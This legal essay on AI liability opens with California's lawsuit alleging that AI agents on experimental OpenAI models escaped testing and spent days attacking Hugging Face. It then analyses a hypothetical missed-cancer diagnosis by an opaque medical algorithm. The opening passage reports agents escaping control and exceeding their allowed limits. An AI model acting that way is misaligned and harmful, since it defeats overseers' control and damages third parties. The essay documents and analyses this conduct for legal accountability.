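California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is a pending case about a developer's safeguards, although it isn't a negligence claim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

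The state's case is about what OpenAI did before and during the attack, and does not depend on whether the agents acted reasonably. The California Attorney General alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the protections it builds into public releases. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own policies. The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Because these models were experimental, the case illustrates Ramakrishnan's point that developers can cause harm without selling anything.

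Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published technical and independent reports. In a negligence case, his point about other labs would matter more under Choi's professional custom standard than under ordinary care. Even then, OpenAI would have to show that its precautions matched those of other labs, not only that they had identified the same challenge.

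The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published on 23 November, covers Attorney General Rob Bonta's public comments on the filing and mentions no ruling.

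## A wrong diagnosis by an unexplained algorithm, and what a court can prove

Anyone at the junction could have seen the driverless car's mistake. But when software misses a cancer, the patient may not find out for a year or more, and even the developer may be unable to say what went wrong.

In a hypothetical claim from an American state, a woman with old scars on her lungs has a chest scan. Her hospital uses a self-learning system that clears normal scans by itself and sends suspicious ones to a radiologist. The system clears her scan. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds a lung tumour that has spread. A radiologist there reviews the first scan and points out a small shadow beside one of the scars. The developer's engineers accept that the shadow is there but can't explain why their system cleared the scan.

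### The evidence and who holds it

The woman sues the developer for negligence. The second hospital's records prove her injury, and a company that sells diagnostic software would struggle to deny that it owes patients a duty of care. She needs an oncologist to prove causation. If her chance of a cure was 70% at the first scan and is 20% now, the delay probably deprived her of a cure.

Breach is harder to prove, because the hospital and the developer hold almost everything she needs.

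| Evidence | What it can show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The scan and her medical history | What information the system had, and what it lacked | Hospital |
| The log | The system's score, its settings and any warnings | Hospital or developer |
| The model version in use that day | Which program made the decision | Developer |
| Training and test data | Whether the developer included patients like her | Developer |
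| Error rates for similar patients | How often the system misses cancers beside scars | Developer, perhaps the hospital |
| A rerun of her scan | Whether the result repeats, and what changes it | Nobody until the parties run it |

An American court can order both organisations to hand over relevant records before trial. Suppose the log shows that her scan scored 0.22, and the system refers only scans above 0.30. The developer has since updated the software three times, and the current version flags the scan. That suggests improvement was possible, but it doesn't show what happened on the day, so engineers rerun the scan on the old version. If it scores 0.22 again, a one-off glitch is unlikely. If it scores 0.41, the original score may have come from a corrupted file, a wrong setting or a system whose answers vary from one run to the next.

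The log may no longer exist. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, discusses how English courts treat missing records. In one case, an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the injured worker's evidence. In another, the court refused to draw any conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months would have deleted this woman's log eight months before she learned of the tumour.

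### What a court can answer without an explanation

The lawyers could easily confuse three questions: why the system cleared the scan, whether clearing it was reasonable on the information available, and whether the developer took care. Only the first depends on the model's inner workings.

To judge the decision itself, the court can start with the scan. A radiologist who knows about the tumour will find the shadow more easily than one who doesn't, so a fair test would mix the scan with a hundred others and give them all to radiologists who know nothing about the case. The court can also look at error rates. These invented figures cover 1,000 patients with cancer:

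| Patients with cancer | Missed by the software | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with scarred lungs | 30 | 15 |
| 900 others | 45 | 90 |
| **All 1,000** | **75** | **105** |

The software is better than the radiologists overall but misses twice as many cancers in people like her. Suppose also that, among every 10,000 scarred patients scanned, 418 score between 0.20 and 0.30, and 18 of those have cancer. Her score therefore meant a risk of about 4.3%. If a missed cancer causes $200,000 of harm on average, the expected harm of clearing such a patient is

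0.043 × $200,000 = $8,600

A second look by a radiologist might cost $1,000, including the worry and extra tests for healthy patients. Under the Hand formula, clearing the patient's scan was unreasonable, and the court can conclude this without knowing how the system produced 0.22.

The developer may still have been careful. If it tested the system on only ten cancer patients with scarred lungs and the true miss rate was 30%, it had about a 15% chance of seeing one miss or none, so the results may not have looked alarming. The court would then have to decide whether a careful developer would have tested more patients. The evidence for that would be test plans, emails and complaints from hospitals. If an engineer had reported the problem and the developer released the system anyway, it would clearly have been careless, even if nobody ever understood how the model worked.

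An explanation becomes more useful when the woman has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the model to miss her tumour. Even then, engineers could test this without an explanation by retraining the model twenty times with more scans of scarred lungs and running her scan through each new version. If seventeen versions flagged it, better training would probably have caught the tumour. The experiment would be expensive, and she would need the developer's data to run it.

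### Whether judges should demand explanations

Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should ask for explanations anyway. An explanation can expose errors and bias, and people find decisions fairer when they can see the reasons for them. She proposes that courts decide case by case what counts as a good explanation, because judges, jurors and engineers need different kinds. Developers would then build tools to meet the courts' demands.

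Some of the explanations she describes cover the whole model. They set out what data the developer used, what goal it gave the system and how it tested the result. Others concern a single decision. An expert might change one feature of the scan and see whether the result changes. Another method is to build a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the original. Researchers built a decision tree to imitate a system that predicted diabetes, and used it to trace the influence of factors such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence.

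Deeks accepts that explanations cost money, may reduce accuracy and can expose trade secrets. To protect those secrets, she suggests that a judge could examine the algorithm in private or appoint an independent reviewer bound to confidentiality. Her detailed examples are government rule-making and criminal sentencing, where officials already have to give reasons. Her case is weaker in an injury claim because a private developer has no such general duty to a patient.

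Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, doubt that the usual methods reveal the reasons at all. They distinguish an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow, from an explanation that somebody adds to an opaque one afterwards. The added explanation is a second model. Their main example is LIME, a program that explains one prediction at a time. Call the original system f and the simple imitation h. LIME looks for the h that makes this total as small as possible:

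mismatch between f and h + complexity of h

mismatch = sum over nearby cases z of π(z) × [f(z) − h(z)]²

The nearby cases z would be altered copies of the woman's scan, and π(z) gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. This produces a simple formula that roughly matches the system's scores around her scan. But someone has to choose what counts as close, how to measure the mismatch and how complex the formula can be, and mathematics doesn't determine those choices. So two honest experts could explain the same score differently, one attributing it to the scar and the other to the brightness of the image.

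Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design" because h only imitates f and may not contain the factors that produced the score. They add that these explanations can't support blame, since we usually blame people for the reasons they acted on.

Their criticism is strongest against surrogate models. If an expert digitally removes the scar and the original system's score rises from 0.22 to 0.61, the result shows how that system itself behaves, although other changes might raise the score too. The point about blame also matters less in court than in morality, because a negligence court can find a decision inadequate without knowing the motive behind it, as in the haystack case.

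Babic and Cohen would prefer that people face the choice between accuracy and interpretability openly. Suppose an interpretable system would miss 120 of the 1,000 cancers and the opaque one would miss 75. A court that insisted on the interpretable system would get clearer evidence, but the system would miss 45 more cancers.

### Inferring negligence from the accident

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who couldn't say what had gone wrong inside. The court accepted the fall as evidence of negligence, since barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless.

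Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) compares opaque software to that warehouse. Driverless vehicles record their surroundings in detail, so investigators can reconstruct a crash without reading the code. If nothing suggests that the injured person or anyone else outside the vehicle caused the crash, a court could infer that the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer would have to produce evidence against the inference. In most states jurors may accept or reject such an inference, but in a few it becomes a presumption that the defendant must rebut.

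By September 2018, California had reports of 86 accidents involving vehicles in autonomous mode. According to Casey, investigators assigned fault in all of them and found the vehicle at fault in only two. But the accidents were mostly simple collisions, and none of the findings formally relied on *res ipsa*.

Berz thinks the doctrine will often fail for medical AI. Even a well-tested system misses some cancers, and control is spread among developers, hospitals and doctors. Some invented numbers show how much the type of mistake matters. Suppose one developer in ten is careless, and that careless developers' systems miss 150 cancers in 1,000 while careful developers' systems miss 75. After a single miss, the probability that the developer was careless is

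(0.1 × 0.150) ÷ (0.1 × 0.150 + 0.9 × 0.075) = 18%

That is far short of the "more likely than not" standard a claimant must meet. Now suppose the tumour is large and obvious, and that careless developers' systems miss 50 in 1,000 such tumours while careful developers' systems miss only one. The same calculation gives an 85% chance that the developer was careless. A patient with an obvious tumour could therefore rely on the miss itself, but the woman, whose tumour was a small shadow beside a scar, would also need the error rates.

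### Technical standards as evidence

The developer will probably reply that it followed recognised standards. It might hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to prove a claim. Judges ask what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, and whether it existed at the time. Many disputes are about whether an expert used a standard properly. The sample was fairly small and came mostly from older technologies, so any lessons for AI are predictions.

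The certificate would therefore help the developer show that it had a process for managing risk. The woman could answer that the process never covered scarred lungs. If the developer's own policy required separate tests for such patients and its staff skipped them, she could cite the policy as evidence against the developer. An industry standard published after her scan could help show that separate tests were feasible, but not that careful developers were already doing them.

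Legislatures can give standards more weight. Hurwitz and Lu note that some state laws presume a product is sound if it meets certain standards, and that a few make compliance practically conclusive for narrow categories of product. Without such a law, following a standard doesn't guarantee protection from liability.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

A European patient may soon find it easier to win compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so the older rules would apply to a system already in use in 2025.

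Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

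Another presumption fits opaque software especially well. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. The 30% miss rate for scarred patients might be enough to trigger this presumption. The court would judge whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, rather than whether one decision was reasonable.

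A directive takes effect through national laws, and these may not all be ready. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that Germany's new rules would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria's government had still not put its bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped claimants prove fault. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules.

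### When a doctor overrides the system

Now suppose the system flagged the scan, but a radiologist looked at it and dismissed the warning. The woman would sue the radiologist, and her lawyer would point out that the software misses fewer cancers than radiologists do.

Berz argues that this isn't enough. Under English law a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion stands up to logic. Average accuracy is relevant, but the court has to judge one decision about one patient. The software may be worse for patients like this one, as it is in the invented figures, and a doctor can't properly assess advice that comes without reasons she can understand.

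Berz would expect a doctor to follow the system, or explain why not, only if regulators had approved it and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to England's health service, had endorsed it. The doctor must also be able to find out what the system is for, where it performs badly and what influenced the particular result. Evidence that such a system does badly with scarred lungs might justify ignoring it, but general unease would not.

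The same reasoning applies to a doctor who follows the software. In Berz's example, a tool fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor orders no further tests. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, but not if the patient's symptoms or other results clearly contradicted it.

Berz says that a claimant would have to show that the system was better than this particular doctor, not just the average one. This step in the argument is doubtful because negligence law normally holds people to a common standard, as she explains herself, and a below-average radiologist has more reason than others to take the warning seriously. The argument also relies on doctors adding something the software lacks. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better still. If that advantage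 disappeared, overriding an endorsed system would be much harder to defend.

### What jurors do with the algorithm's share of the blame

Suppose the case against the developer reaches an American jury. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

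Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person using it and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once the AI was removed, the company's share would have risen to 55% if it had taken over the AI's share. Instead, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with a larger share than before. Some of that is arithmetic, because everyone's share grows when one party drops out. After the researchers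 allowed for this, the pattern remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

In the last stage, participants learned rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change who paid. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the threshold where this happened, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group whose rules had no such threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let victims recover full damages from any careless company or user without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help the victims.

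The respondents answered a survey individually, without lawyers, a judge or jury deliberation, and none of the stories involved a diagnosis. Still, the results show a risk for any test that judges the algorithm itself. Jurors may decide that the software behaved unreasonably and then assign part of its fault to the hospital, or to the patient for not seeking a second opinion.

### The decisions left to the judge

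If the algorithm's reasonableness is at issue, the judge has to decide whether a reasonableness test should apply to this kind of system at all, or whether products liability is enough. Chagal-Feferkorn raised that question in a 2019 article, which also contains the principle that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. The abstract of the 2021 article gives the judge aims to balance but no guidance on handling the evidence.

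Chagal-Feferkorn does not set out the remaining decisions, which follow from the missed-cancer case. The judge must decide which version of the software to assess and on what information, which here means the old version and the scan as it was that day. The judge must also choose which patients to use for comparison, because the software looks good on the figures for all patients but bad on those for patients with scarred lungs. Patients with scarred lungs are the better choice because the hospital knew about the scars and the risk was different for these patients.

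The judge could let the case go ahead without an explanation of the algorithm's decision, since the scan, the score and the error rates are enough to assess it. If the developer had destroyed the old version of the algorithm despite a duty to keep it, the jury could hold that against the company. The judge should tell the jurors who is responsible for the algorithm before they divide the fault, so that they don't assign its share to the patient.

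The woman wins under those rulings. Clearing her scan was unreasonable, and the developer pays even if it tested the algorithm carefully. If the judge had considered only whether the developer was careful, the verdict would have depended on whether ten test patients were enough.
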